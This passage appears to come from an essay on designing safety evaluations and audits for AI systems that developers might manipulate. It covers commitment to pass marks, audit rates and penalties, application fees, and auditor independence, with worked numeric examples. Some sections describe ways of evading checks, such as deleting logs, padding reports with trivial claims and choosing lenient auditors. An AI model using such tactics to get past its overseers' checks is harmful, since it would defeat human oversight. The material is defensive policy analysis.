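Frankel and Kartik illustrate this with an evaluator that starts from data nobody had a reason to manipulate. A statistical fit gives *β* = 1, so the evaluator uses that. People then inflate their scores, a fresh fit gives a lower figure, and the evaluator updates its rule. It may eventually settle at 0.7, where a fit to the data people produce under that rule also gives 0.7. But it would do better to commit to about 0.6. People would then manipulate less, and a new fit would give about 0.75, so the evaluator would have to keep using 0.6 even though its own data seemed to support a higher figure.

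These figures are only illustrative, but they nearly match the simplest version of the model, in which gaming skill is unrelated to quality. The next table shows the error for that version, scaled so that ignoring the score gives an error of 1.

| Weight on the score (*β*) | Weight the resulting data would justify | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

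Moving from 0.7 to 0.6 makes the scores more informative, which would reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.24 if the evaluator used them fully. Underusing them adds back 0.03, so the error falls to 0.27. A small step down from 0.7 always helps, because slightly underusing the scores adds very little error, while the reduction in manipulation removes more.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from noticing the manipulation, and committing in advance adds about a tenth more. Commitment may add nothing if better parties also find it easier to raise their scores. The scores can then reveal quality perfectly even though everyone inflates them, so the evaluator should respond to them in full.

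### When to be harsher and when to be softer

Perez-Richet and Skreta's evaluator raises the pass mark above the real requirement. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, find that it is sometimes better to lower it. In their model, a manager commits to a pass mark on a test scored between 0 and 1, and a candidate then chooses how much effort to put into improving her score. They call a pass mark *harsh* if it is higher than the evidence would justify once it is available, and *soft* if it is lower.

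Unfit candidates try hardest when the pass mark is in the middle. If it is very low, they will probably pass anyway, and if it is very high, extra effort will probably be wasted. To discourage this effort, the manager should lower a pass mark that is already low or raise one that is already high. The pass mark starts low when most candidates are fit and high when most are unfit.

In one of Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's examples, an unfit candidate who faces a pass mark of *s* puts in effort of *s*(1 − *s*), which is greatest when *s* is 0.5. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and fit candidates have a fixed readiness of two thirds, the best pass marks are as follows.

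| Candidates who are unfit | Pass mark without commitment | Pass mark with commitment | Change in unfit candidates' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.18 |
| 55% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.20 to 0.15 |

The advice reverses if the pass mark mainly affects the effort of fit candidates. Their effort makes the test more informative, so the manager wants to encourage it by moving the pass mark towards the middle. Graduate schools may be in this position when they set qualifying exams, since well-prepared students can gain a lot from studying and badly prepared ones only a little. A safety regulator would be in the same position if developers of safe systems had to do a lot of honest work to document them, and developers of unsafe systems could do little to cheat.

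To use this result, an evaluator has to weigh how common unsafe systems are and how bad each kind of mistake is. In the running example, approving every system has an expected loss of 2.70 and rejecting every system has one of 0.70, so the evaluator leans towards rejection. If its main worry is manipulation, it should therefore set a harsher standard than the evidence justifies. If 95% of systems were safe, approving all of them would have an expected loss of 0.45 and rejecting all of them 0.95, and the standard should be softer than the evidence justifies. Committing to a soft standard also leaves every candidate better off than making no commitment.

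Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun suggest that American drug approvals may fit this pattern. The Food and Drug Administration gives some promising drugs a "breakthrough" designation on early evidence, and has approved a few of them even though later trials showed little benefit. A softer standard for promising drugs would discourage companies from manipulating those trials. But the agency may instead have approved the drugs under pressure from patients, and their paper leaves the question to future empirical work.

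The two models give different results on softness because they treat manipulation differently. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, enough effort guarantees a developer any score, so a higher pass mark always makes cheating harder. In Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's model, effort only improves the odds, and lowering an already low pass mark makes cheating less useful. An evaluator choosing between the models should find out whether a developer that manipulates can be sure of the result.

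The best test design also depends on whether developers respond by cheating or by making their systems safer. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, study an evaluator that has two requirements and must never approve anyone who falls short of either. If developers can only cheat, the evaluator should make both tests stricter than the real requirements and hold them one after the other in a fixed, known order. This order makes the tests easier to pass, which compensates qualified developers for the added strictness. If developers respond by improving, the evaluator should test for exactly what it requires and hold both tests at once. With separate tests, for instance, a bank could buy liquid assets to pass a liquidity test and then sell them to pass a test of its borrowing. With simultaneous tests, it has to meet both requirements together.

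Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun also consider letting candidates skip the test. A candidate who admits to being unfit gets a small chance of being hired, equal to what she could expect from taking the test and manipulating it. She accepts, so nobody wastes effort on manipulation. The manager prefers this to a pass mark alone whenever testing is worthwhile. In the running example, this option would add nothing to the 40% rule, which already stops unsafe developers from manipulating.

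### A limit on how hard one can test

Cetemen and Dilmé show in *Dynamic Test Design* (October 2026) that the threat of manipulation limits how far an evaluator watching a system over time can rely on more intensive testing to catch manipulation.

An employer keeps a new worker on probation. Good workers always work hard, and a bad worker can imitate them at a constant cost. The employer looks for two kinds of conclusive news: a pass, which only hard work can produce, and a failure, which only slacking can produce. She learns nothing if the bad worker imitates the good one, since both then produce the same evidence. The test must therefore be weak enough for him to prefer slacking:

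pass rate × (*H* − *V*) + failure rate × (*V* − *F*) ≤ *c*

*H* is the value to the bad worker of being hired, *F* the value of being fired, *V* the value of his current position and *c* the cost of imitation per unit of time. The left-hand side is what he would gain from imitation. Cetemen and Dilmé call the limit an *information budget*. It is proportional to *c*, so if *c* halves, the employer can test only half as intensively.

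In one of their examples, with a year as the unit of time, being hired is worth 1, being fired is worth −1, and imitating a good worker reduces the bad worker's payoff by 1.6 a year. When the bad worker's position is worth −0.44, the employer can run a test that would catch him slacking an average of 2.9 times a year, or one that a good worker would pass an average of 1.1 times a year. If either test were more intensive, he would start imitating. If imitation reduced his payoff by 1 a year or less, the employer could test so little that she would do better to hire or fire at once.

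The employer's best choice depends on what the bad worker has to lose. If his prospects are already poor, he loses little by being fired, so she can look hard for failures without frightening him into good behaviour. If his prospects are good, he gains little by passing, so she can look hard for passes. Looking only for passes gives good workers an answer sooner and keeps bad ones waiting longer, while looking only for failures does the reverse.

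The employer has a looser budget if she can commit to a policy in advance. If she promises never to fire anyone and to hire only after a pass, the bad worker's position is worth 0 instead of −0.44, so passing gains him less, and she can run a test that good workers pass 1.6 times a year. But she will want to break this promise if a worker goes long enough without a pass, because she becomes almost certain that he is bad and still has to pay for his probation. The other policy that can be worth committing to has a similar problem. She searches for failures as hard as she can and doesn't hire the worker until he passes, so she will want to break her promise once the lack of failures has made her almost certain that he is good.

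The model assumes that the employer doesn't value good behaviour for its own sake, but a safety evaluator may. If an unsafe system had to imitate a safe one for as long as it was in use, intensive testing could prevent harm even if the evaluator learned nothing from it.

### Making applicants stake money

An evaluator can also discourage unsafe developers from applying at all. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) describes Tetenov's 2016 result that a regulator seeking the best worst-case outcome should keep a bad proposal's chance of approval no higher than the cost of the experiment divided by the value of approval. For a $10 million drug trial, the limit is 10% if approval is worth $100 million, the conventional 5% if it is worth $200 million, and 1% if it is worth $1 billion.

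Bates and colleagues keep the test and adjust the prize. In their scheme the applicant pays for the trial and receives a licence whose value depends on the results, for example because the regulator caps the profits or limits how widely the company may sell the drug. The licence's value divided by the cost of the trial has to be what statisticians call an *e-value*, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the drug doesn't work. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) gives the applicant's expected profit as:

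expected profit = cost of trial × (average e-value − 1)

In the $10 million trial, 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If a pass earns a licence worth $200 million, or 20 times the stake, the average e-value for an ineffective drug is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the company expects to break even. For an effective drug, it is 0.80 × 20 = 16, and the company expects a profit of $150 million.

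The regulator can offer several licences, each with its own test, and let applicants choose. A company that is confident in its drug might accept a test that only 0.5% of ineffective drugs pass, in return for a licence worth up to $2 billion. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that a well-designed menu of these options can lead each applicant to pick the test that suits what it privately knows. The regulator then achieves the same trade-off between approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones as if it had known what the applicants knew from the start.

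Applicants also decide how much evidence to collect, so simple approval rules may not work as intended. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds that, under some conditions, a more lenient threshold makes an applicant less likely to pass.

These schemes rely on knowing how often a bad product passes. If developers can manipulate the test, the evaluator has to use the pass rate after manipulation. In the running example, if the evaluator approves every pass, an unsafe developer that manipulates expects 0.65 of the value of approval. A non-refundable fee slightly above 0.65 would keep all unsafe developers away. A safe developer expects 0.95, so it would still apply and keep almost 0.30 after the fee. The evaluator would wrongly reject the 5% of safe systems that fail, but its loss would be only 0.035.

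But if approval were worth $500 million, the fee would be $325 million, which a small company with a safe system might not be able to raise. It would also deter any developer that needed more than $150 million of profit to cover its costs. A deposit that the evaluator returned after a pass would be easier on safe developers, but it would be almost useless here because manipulated systems fail only 5% of the time, so the deposit would have to be 13 times the value of approval. If manipulation were free, safe and unsafe developers would expect the same payoff from applying, so no fee could separate them.

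For the fee to work, the evaluator must also commit in advance to rejecting applicants that fail the test. Once the fee deters unsafe developers, every applicant is safe, including those that fail, so the evaluator would want to approve them all. If developers expected that, unsafe ones could pay the fee, skip the manipulation and still gain from applying.

### Will the evaluator keep to its rule?

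All of these rules require the evaluator to do things that look wasteful at the time. Under the 40% rule, it has to reject most of the systems that pass, even though approving them would have a lower expected loss. A more accurate test makes approval more tempting. After a pass on the more accurate test, rejecting has an expected loss of 0.957, compared with 0.389 for approving. A regulator would also find it hard to tell a company, and the patients or customers waiting for its product, that the product had been rejected by lottery.

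One answer is to make the test itself stricter, in a way the person who decides can't undo. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that in their main model an evaluator who can commit to a test gains nothing more by also committing to a decision. In the running example, suppose an independent laboratory runs the test and reports a randomly chosen 40% of passes as passes and everything else as failures. A system with a reported pass is 91.7% likely to be safe, so the evaluator is willing to approve it. After a reported failure the probability is 61%, so the evaluator is willing to reject it. The evaluator will do this without having committed to either decision in advance, and the loss is 0.65.

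This works only if the laboratory withholds the original results from the evaluator, which conflicts with the usual demand for transparency. The result must also be final. If a rejected developer could resubmit the same system once, manipulation would raise an unsafe system's chance of approval by 46 percentage points instead of 30, and every unsafe developer would manipulate.

Related work also separates scoring from the final decision. Frankel and Kartik describe a model by Ball in which an intermediary that shares the evaluator's aims combines several measurements into one score. The intermediary can commit to the formula, and the evaluator then does whatever seems best given the score. *Score-based mechanisms*, a preliminary draft by Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), finds several settings in which the best rule can leave the final decision to a third party that has made no commitments.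 For AI, this suggests that whoever designs the test and reports the score should not be under the same pressure to approve as whoever makes the decision.

A law or contract can also fix the consequences of a result. Cetemen and Dilmé give the example of a probationary job where a successful assessment guarantees a permanent post and a clear failure means dismissal. This commitment is limited, because the employer can still choose how to test and when to stop. Cetemen and Dilmé warn that a firm's announced policy may not bind a manager who would rather end a costly probation early. A licensing law that let the regulator waive the standard would have the same weakness.

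An evaluator that expects many more cases may follow its rule to protect its reputation. Breaking the 40% rule once reduces its expected loss by 0.172, the difference between the expected losses from rejecting and approving a system that passed the original test. If developers then stopped believing the rule, the evaluator would lose 0.05 on every later case, and after four cases these losses would exceed what it gained. But developers have to be able to see that the evaluator broke the rule. If the lottery is private, an evaluator that approves a few too many passing systems can attribute the excess to chance, so it would need to hold the lottery in public.

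Reputation does little to sustain a less sensitive rule when evaluators compete. Frankel and Kartik observe that a bank giving credit scores less weight than the data justified would lose out to other banks, even if they would all make better loans by doing so together. Companies that buy AI systems, or countries that compete to host their developers, may be in the same position. A government then has to impose the less sensitive rule, or the evaluators have to agree on it.

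Limited release is probably easier to defend in public than a lottery. If a pass earned a developer a release worth 40% of full approval, and the harm from unsafe systems shrank in proportion, the incentives and the expected loss would be the same as under the 40% rule. The evaluator would still have to avoid extending the release just because the system had passed, but it could reasonably do so given new evidence that the developer had no chance to manipulate.

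## How often to audit and how heavily to penalise

An evaluator can audit some passing systems instead of rejecting some by lottery. An *audit* here means investigating how the developer got its result, for example by going through its training data and test logs. Audits cost money, so the evaluator has to decide which results to audit, how often, and what should happen to a developer that fails.

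### Which results to audit

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies when it is worth paying to check what someone reports. In one version of his model, an investor finances a firm's project, and only the firm sees how much the project earns. The investor must pay to learn the true figure, so the two sides agree in advance which reports will lead to a check. Under the best fixed rule, the firm pays a set amount without being checked. If it reports low earnings, the check takes place and the firm pays less. This looks like an ordinary loan with a bankruptcy procedure.

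Reports of low earnings get checked because a dishonest firm would gain by making them. The only false report that benefits a developer is a pass, so the evaluator needs to audit only passes. Townsend also shows that random checks can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule. The evaluator doesn't have to catch every lie, as long as the developer can't expect to gain by lying.

### The audit rate that deters manipulation

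Suppose an audit in the running example always detects manipulation and never accuses an honest developer. The evaluator approves every pass unless an audit finds manipulation. Without audits, an unsafe developer's net gain from manipulation would be 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 of the value of approval. A manipulator passes the test 95% of the time. If the evaluator then audits it, it loses the approval and pays any penalty on top. With the penalty measured against the value of approval, manipulation stops paying when:

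0.95 × audit rate × (1 + penalty) ≥ 0.45

| Penalty on top of losing approval | Share of passes to audit | Audits per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 343 |
| Equal to the value of approval | 24% | 172 |
| Four times the value of approval | 9.5% | 69 |

Nobody manipulates in any row, so the false approval rate is 20%, the false rejection rate is 5%, and the expected loss is 0.575 plus the cost of the audits.

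If an audit detects manipulation only half the time, the evaluator has to audit twice as often. Without a penalty, it would have to audit 95% of passes.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives the same kind of condition for lenders and admissions offices. In its example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential for 0.6, or lie by inflating their income for 0.3 or their assets for 0.2. Getting caught costs 2. If the lender detects 5% of lies, the expected cost of inflating assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. How easy evidence is to game therefore depends on how the evaluator checks it as well as on the evidence itself.

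### The temptation to stop auditing

Once audits have deterred every developer from manipulating evidence, they find no manipulation. The evaluator could then save money by approving the next passing result without an audit, but if developers expected this, they would start manipulating again.

Suppose each audit adds 0.05 to the evaluator's loss, on the scale where rejecting a safe system adds 1. An evaluator that can't commit to auditing will audit only if enough developers manipulate to make it worthwhile. An audit that finds manipulation prevents a loss of 9, so about one pass in 180 has to be manipulated, which happens when 1.4% of unsafe developers manipulate. The evaluator's loss is then 0.604, including the loss from auditing.

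The size of the penalty doesn't enter this calculation. Without commitment, a higher penalty leads to fewer audits but doesn't change the amount of manipulation or the evaluator's loss. Gall and Maniadis (2017), in *Evaluating Solutions for the Problem of False Positives*, point out the same feature in the Cops and Robbers game, where the rate of robbery depends only on the police's payoffs and the rate of patrolling depends on the robbers' payoffs.

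An evaluator that can commit to its audit rate does better than one that can't, and penalties reduce its loss further, from 0.592 with no penalty to 0.578 with a penalty of four times the value of approval. Commitment matters more when audits are expensive. If each audit cost more than about 0.21, an evaluator that couldn't commit would never audit, and its loss would go back to 0.70. With commitment and the largest penalty in the table, auditing would be better than approving 40% of passes by lottery at any cost up to 1.09 per audit.

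The evaluator can make its commitment to audit more credible by publishing its audit rate, drawing the cases in public and setting aside money only for audits. It should also judge an audit programme by whether the audits took place. A programme that catches nobody may be working perfectly, or its audits may be too weak to find anything. To find out which, the evaluator can slip known cases of manipulation into the sample and see whether the auditors find them.

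### Wrongly accused developers

In the table, higher penalties require fewer audits, but a developer can't pay more than it has. If approval is worth $500 million and a start-up has $100 million, the largest penalty it can pay is 0.2 times the value of approval. The evaluator would then have to audit 39% of its passes, even if the law allows a larger fine. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an evaluator using one audit rate for everyone deters those with the most to lose and often does best to tolerate some cheating by the rest.

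Audits can also wrongly find manipulation. If this happens in 5% of the honest passes they examine, the required audit rates rise only slightly, and the evaluator's loss with no penalty rises from 0.575 to 0.578, excluding the cost of audits. But if the audits deter all manipulation, every developer accused of it is innocent.

| Penalty on top of losing approval | Safe developers wrongly accused, per 1,000 systems | Loss to each, if approval is worth $500 million |
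|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | $500 million |
| Equal to the value of approval | 8 | $1 billion |
| Four times the value of approval | 3 | $2.5 billion |

The total loss to these developers is about $8 billion in each row, but with a higher penalty it falls on fewer of them. This favours lower penalties, because harm often rises faster than the amount lost. A loss of $2.5 billion may bankrupt a company that could survive a loss of $500 million. If harm were proportional to the loss, the evaluator might as well choose the high penalty and save on audits.

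Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that harm does rise faster, and compare the choices of a private firm and of a planner who cares about everyone affected. The firm wants accurate decisions and cheap audits but doesn't bear the harm to the people it wrongly accuses. It therefore chooses the highest penalty allowed and as little auditing as possible. The planner chooses a lower penalty and audits more. If harm rises with the square of the loss from getting caught, the planner's best choice for that loss is:

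loss when caught = √[2(*qα* + *c*) / (*κqα*)]

Here *q* is the share of applicants who are honest and qualified, *α* is how often an audit flags one of them compared with how often it flags a cheat, *c* is the cost of auditing and *κ* is the weight the planner gives to the harm. With the values from one of the paper's simulations, the planner's best penalty is a loss of about 4.8 times the value of acceptance, and the planner has to detect 18% of cheats to deter the applicants with the most to gain from cheating. The firm sets the penalty at the simulation's upper limit, 8 times the value of acceptance, and needs to detect only 11% to deter the same applicants.

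The gain from cheating doesn't appear in the penalty formula, so if cheating becomes more profitable, the planner should audit more often and keep the penalty the same. A public regulator may behave like the private firm if its superiors judge it only by its error rates and audit spending.

Extra audits harm honest developers too. In the running example, an evaluator that audited every pass, without a penalty, would wrongly accuse 33 safe developers instead of 16, with no manipulation left to deter. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, under their assumptions, accuracy is highest at the lowest audit rate that deters cheating. Above that rate, more auditing only adds false accusations, and eventually honest applicants stop applying.

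### Hiding the manipulation

So far we have treated the chance that an audit finds manipulation as fixed, but a manipulator can lower it by deleting logs, spreading the work across several teams or coaching staff. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) observes that violators' efforts to avoid getting caught are half the problem of law enforcement but are largely missing from the theory.

Suppose a manipulator in the running example can spend $50 million, a tenth of the value of approval, to halve an audit's chance of finding the manipulation. The original audit rates would no longer deter manipulation. The evaluator would have to audit 74% of passes if there were no penalty, 37% if the penalty equalled the value of approval, and 15% if it were four times that value.

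Higher penalties also give developers that manipulate anyway more reason to hide the evidence. At an audit rate of 24%, halving the chance of detection saves such a developer 0.22 of the value of approval if the penalty equals that value, and 0.56 if the penalty is four times as large. The evaluator could also penalise hiding evidence, but a developer that still does it would then have a reason to conceal the hiding.

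The law can't regulate some kinds of hiding. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives the example of never creating incriminating evidence. It finds that deterring some kinds of avoidance doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall or improve deterrence of the original offence. A developer that faces a heavy fine for deleting logs might stop creating them. An evaluator that wants to audit logs therefore has to require developers to create them.

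In *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, Tabbach views avoidance more favourably because the money offenders spend on it can partly replace punishments that are more expensive for society, such as prison. He also questions whether the possibility of avoidance is a reason to keep penalties below the maximum. In the running example, hiding raises the total cost of manipulation from 0.3 to 0.4, but it also makes audits half as effective, so the evaluator ends up needing more of them. Tabbach's point would be stronger if hiding cost the same but had little effect on detection.

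The timing of penalties affects what people hide and when. *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) describes how American law concentrates penalties late in a dispute. For example, a witness can commit perjury only under oath, and courts generally treat destroying documents as wrongful only if the party expected a particular lawsuit. Critics say this encourages people to tamper earlier. An AI developer could respond to similar rules by routinely deleting unfavourable results before any inquiry begins. The duty to keep records should therefore start when testing does.

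Critics also complain that the law is too lax about tampering, and that it relies too much on punishment and too little on detection. Sanchirico partly defends the law. His example is a manufacturer that first decides whether to design a safe product and later whether to destroy documents about its safety. He argues that if the purpose of a trial is to find out what happened, each additional effort against tampering tends to achieve more than the one before over much of the range, so it makes sense to fight tampering thoroughly or not at all. But if the purpose is to give manufacturers a reason to design safe products, each additional effort achieves less than the one before, and modest enforcement can make sense.

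An evaluator deciding whether to approve an existing system is trying to find out the truth about it. The running example fits Sanchirico's account of that case, because catching 30% of manipulated passes gains the evaluator nothing unless it can also impose a penalty or make a commitment. A regulator that cares mainly about how developers build their next systems could reasonably settle for less enforcement.

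### Long reports and few checks

Audits of a written report usually cover only some of its claims, and AI has made it cheap to write long reports. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate what a partial check can show. Suppose a report contains *n* claims, of which *f* are false, and the evaluator checks *b* of them at random. The report passes if none of the checked claims is false, which happens with probability:

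C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

If two claims out of 20 are false and the evaluator checks five at random, it misses both only if they are among the 15 it doesn't check. The chance of that is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55%. With the same number of false claims and checks in a report of 100 claims, the chance is 90%.

The next table applies this to the running example. Safe developers submit reports with no false claims and unsafe developers submit reports with two. The evaluator has no other evidence.

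| Claims in the report | Unsafe developers that pass five checks | Probability of safety after a pass | Checks needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 91% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 81% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 75% | 20 |
| 100 | 90% | 72% | 49 |

A developer can therefore weaken the check by adding 80 true but unimportant claims. The evaluator will see more reports pass and may think that standards have improved. The evaluator has to keep checking about half of the claims, however long the report becomes, to learn as much from a pass as before.

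Bańka and Chudziak tested these predictions on artificial reports assembled from claims that other researchers had already labelled as supported or unsupported. With five checks and two bad claims, the share of unreliable reports that passed rose from 22% to 88% as the reports grew from 10 to 80 claims. The simulated checker used the labels to identify bad claims, so the experiment mostly confirms the arithmetic. A human checker would also miss some of the false claims they checked. Report length mattered much less when the number of bad claims grew with it. Random checks work reasonably well against general carelessness, but they can easily miss a few deliberate lies in an otherwise accurate report.

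Bańka and Chudziak leave claims of unequal importance to future work, but their formula also shows the benefit of checking the most important claims. Suppose only ten of the 100 claims carry the conclusion, and any lie that matters has to be among them. If two of the ten are false, an evaluator that checks five of the ten at random will miss both 22% of the time. That is the same rate as for a ten-claim report, so padding the report with other claims no longer helps the developer. A pass makes the system 91% likely to be safe, compared with 72% if the five checks were spread randomly across the whole report.

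The evaluator can identify the claims the conclusion depends on by asking whether it would still approve the system if each one were false. DeepMind's claim about humans under ordinary oversight would have been one of them. The evaluator should list these claims itself, because a developer could leave off its weakest ones. It should also wait until the developer has submitted the report before choosing which listed claims to check. If the list might be incomplete, a few random checks of the unlisted claims are worth adding, but they can't replace the targeted ones. If two of the other 90 claims are lies, a single random check among those 90 has only a 2.2% chance of finding one.

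### Why small offences matter

Gall and Maniadis argue that targeting fabricated results while ignoring selective reporting, as a regulator with limited resources might do, can backfire. In their model, two researchers compete for one place in a journal. Each can report honestly, leave out inconvenient results, or fabricate. The journal prefers a fabricated paper to one that omits results, and prefers either to an honest one. If both researchers take the same approach, it chooses at random. Fabrication is also the most burdensome choice, counting guilt, effort and the risk of punishment.

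Against an honest rival, fabrication raises the chance of publication from 50% to 100%. If it costs more than half the value of publication, it isn't worth it, and omission would win just as surely for less. Fabrication makes sense mainly as a way to beat a rival who omits results. When all three kinds of behaviour occur in equilibrium, their shares are:

share that fabricate = 1 − 2 × cost of omission / value of publication

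share that omit = 2 × cost of fabrication / value of publication − 1

Each share depends on the cost of the other offence, as in Cops and Robbers. The table gives some invented costs as fractions of the value of publication.

| Cost of omission | Cost of fabrication | Omit | Fabricate | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
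| More than 0.5 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Strengthening only the deterrents to fabrication leads to more omission and no less fabrication. Strengthening the deterrents to omission reduces fabrication, and if they are strong enough, both practices disappear. Gall and Maniadis therefore favour reporting checklists over government audits for fraud.

The result is less reassuring when researchers differ in how much they mind cheating. In Gall and Maniadis's numerical example of this case, 28.9% of researchers omit results and 10.6% fabricate them. Making omission impossible reduces total misconduct from 39.4% to 21.1%, but all of the remaining misconduct is fabrication, which doubles because some researchers who would have omitted a result make one up instead. Making fabrication impossible raises total misconduct to 40.8%, all of it omission. Gall and Maniadis count both offences as equally harmful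 and acknowledge that the analysis would have to change if fabrication distorts the evidence much more than omission does.

Their model depends on rivalry, so it applies more directly to developers competing for the top of a league table than to developers facing a fixed pass mark. In a league table, requiring developers to register and report every run could reduce manipulation by making it easier to compete honestly. A developer facing a fixed pass mark doesn't need to beat anyone, and if it can no longer select its best run, it may turn to manipulation if it still stands to gain. The evaluator should require complete reporting in both cases, but with a fixed pass mark it should be ready to audit for manipulation as soon as the requirement takes effect.

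### Spending a fixed budget

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it as follows.

1. Set the penalty first, at a level that a guilty developer could pay and a wrongly accused one could survive.
2. List the ways a developer could manipulate the result and work out the audit rate that deters each one, allowing for what the developer could do to hide it.
3. If the money covers those rates for every case, audit at those rates and no more.
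4. If it doesn't, take on fewer cases and audit them at the full rate. Leave the others unapproved until there is money to audit them.
5. Within each audit, check the claims that carry the conclusion before anything else.

The fourth step matters most. Suppose the evaluator can afford 100 audits for every 1,000 systems and imposes no penalty. If it spreads them across all the systems that pass and approves every system it doesn't catch, all the unsafe developers manipulate because they gain by it, 85% of unsafe systems get approved, and the expected loss is 2.33. If it takes on only 291 systems, audits 47% of those that pass, and approves none of the other 709, the expected loss falls to 0.66. With a penalty equal to the value of approval, the same budget covers 582 systems and the expected loss is 0.63.

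The evaluator has to audit every route on the list, because a developer will use whichever one is neglected. If a developer can either train its system on the test questions or alter the logs, at the same cost and with the same effect, the evaluator has to audit for each as often as if it were the only route. Auditing twice as often for one while neglecting the other achieves nothing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when developers have different combinations of routes and the number of inspections is capped, no known method can always find the best allocation quickly. An exact solution is practical when there are only a few routes. If each developer has just one route, the next audit should go where it will deter the greatest amount of harmful cheating for the money spent.

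The evaluator could spend its money on checking directly whether systems are safe instead of on audits. The table compares the two options, assuming that a direct check is always right and that the evaluator would otherwise reject the system.

| Use of the money | Reduction in expected loss per check |
|---|---|
| Direct safety check of a passing system | 0.92 |
| Audit for manipulation, no penalty | 0.36 |
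| Audit for manipulation, penalty equal to the value of approval | 0.73 |
| Audit for manipulation, penalty four times the value of approval | 1.82 |

Without a penalty, a direct check is better value than an audit if it costs up to about two and a half times as much. With the largest penalty, a direct check is better value only if it costs less than half as much as an audit. Direct checks don't rely on a threat, so they also suit an evaluator that can't impose penalties or can't be trusted to keep auditing.

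## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what the auditor may see

In most industries, the company being audited hires the auditor. A report that looks like outside evidence may then be almost as much under the developer's control as the developer's own test results. The last section assumed instead that auditors work for the evaluator and report whatever they find.

### How a developer can influence an outside report

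A developer can choose a lenient auditor, or let the auditor know that future work depends on a favourable report. It can also limit what the auditor examines or sees, and it may be able to stop publication of the report.

Suppose the developer in the running example must have an outside auditor run the test. Nineteen out of twenty auditors run it honestly, and the twentieth passes every system. Developers know which one that is, but the evaluator doesn't.

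| Who picks the auditor | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Expected loss from approving every pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, at random | 24% | 95.25% | 90.3% | 0.681 |
| Developer | 100% | 100% | 70% | 2.70 |

If developers choose their own auditor, they all go to the lenient one, even those with safe systems, because an honest auditor would have a 5% chance of failing them. A single lenient auditor therefore makes every report uninformative. In practice, the lenient auditor might not have time for everyone, and an evaluator that saw who had signed each report might eventually learn which auditor to distrust. But the honest auditors would lose clients in the meantime, which would give them a reason to become more lenient.

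Banning payment by results doesn't fully solve this, because an auditor may still think its next contract depends on this year's findings. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once that client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor with fewer than ten clients, all of them frontier AI developers, would get more than 10% of its fees from at least one of them.

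An audit with a narrow scope can produce an accurate but misleading report. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. An auditor may examine a company's safest product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out when a larger system splits the work into steps. Thieves may also be able to copy the model from a poorly protected server, even if the public service is well protected.

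A developer that can commission an audit in private and withhold the report can still keep evidence from the evaluator. Announcing each audit before it starts makes this veto over publication much less useful to the developer, because the evaluator will know if a report is missing. A veto over the report's wording is harder to counter, because a report is still published and outsiders can't tell what was changed.

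### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's air and water, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on this system, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

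The ordinary system had safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and they reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit that would typically cost about $800 to do properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

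The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would check.
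4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned about $700.

The repeat readings, which Duflo and colleagues call *backchecks*, also showed how often auditors reported falsely. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after an audit visit. They never audited these factories, so they had no business to lose. Near the end of the second year they also made unannounced visits to some factories under the ordinary system, and nobody used those readings to pay or monitor the auditors.

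Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the backchecks showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, while only 19% of the backcheck readings fell in that range. A reading just below the limit was less likely to attract attention than a very low one, and making up a reading cost less than taking one.

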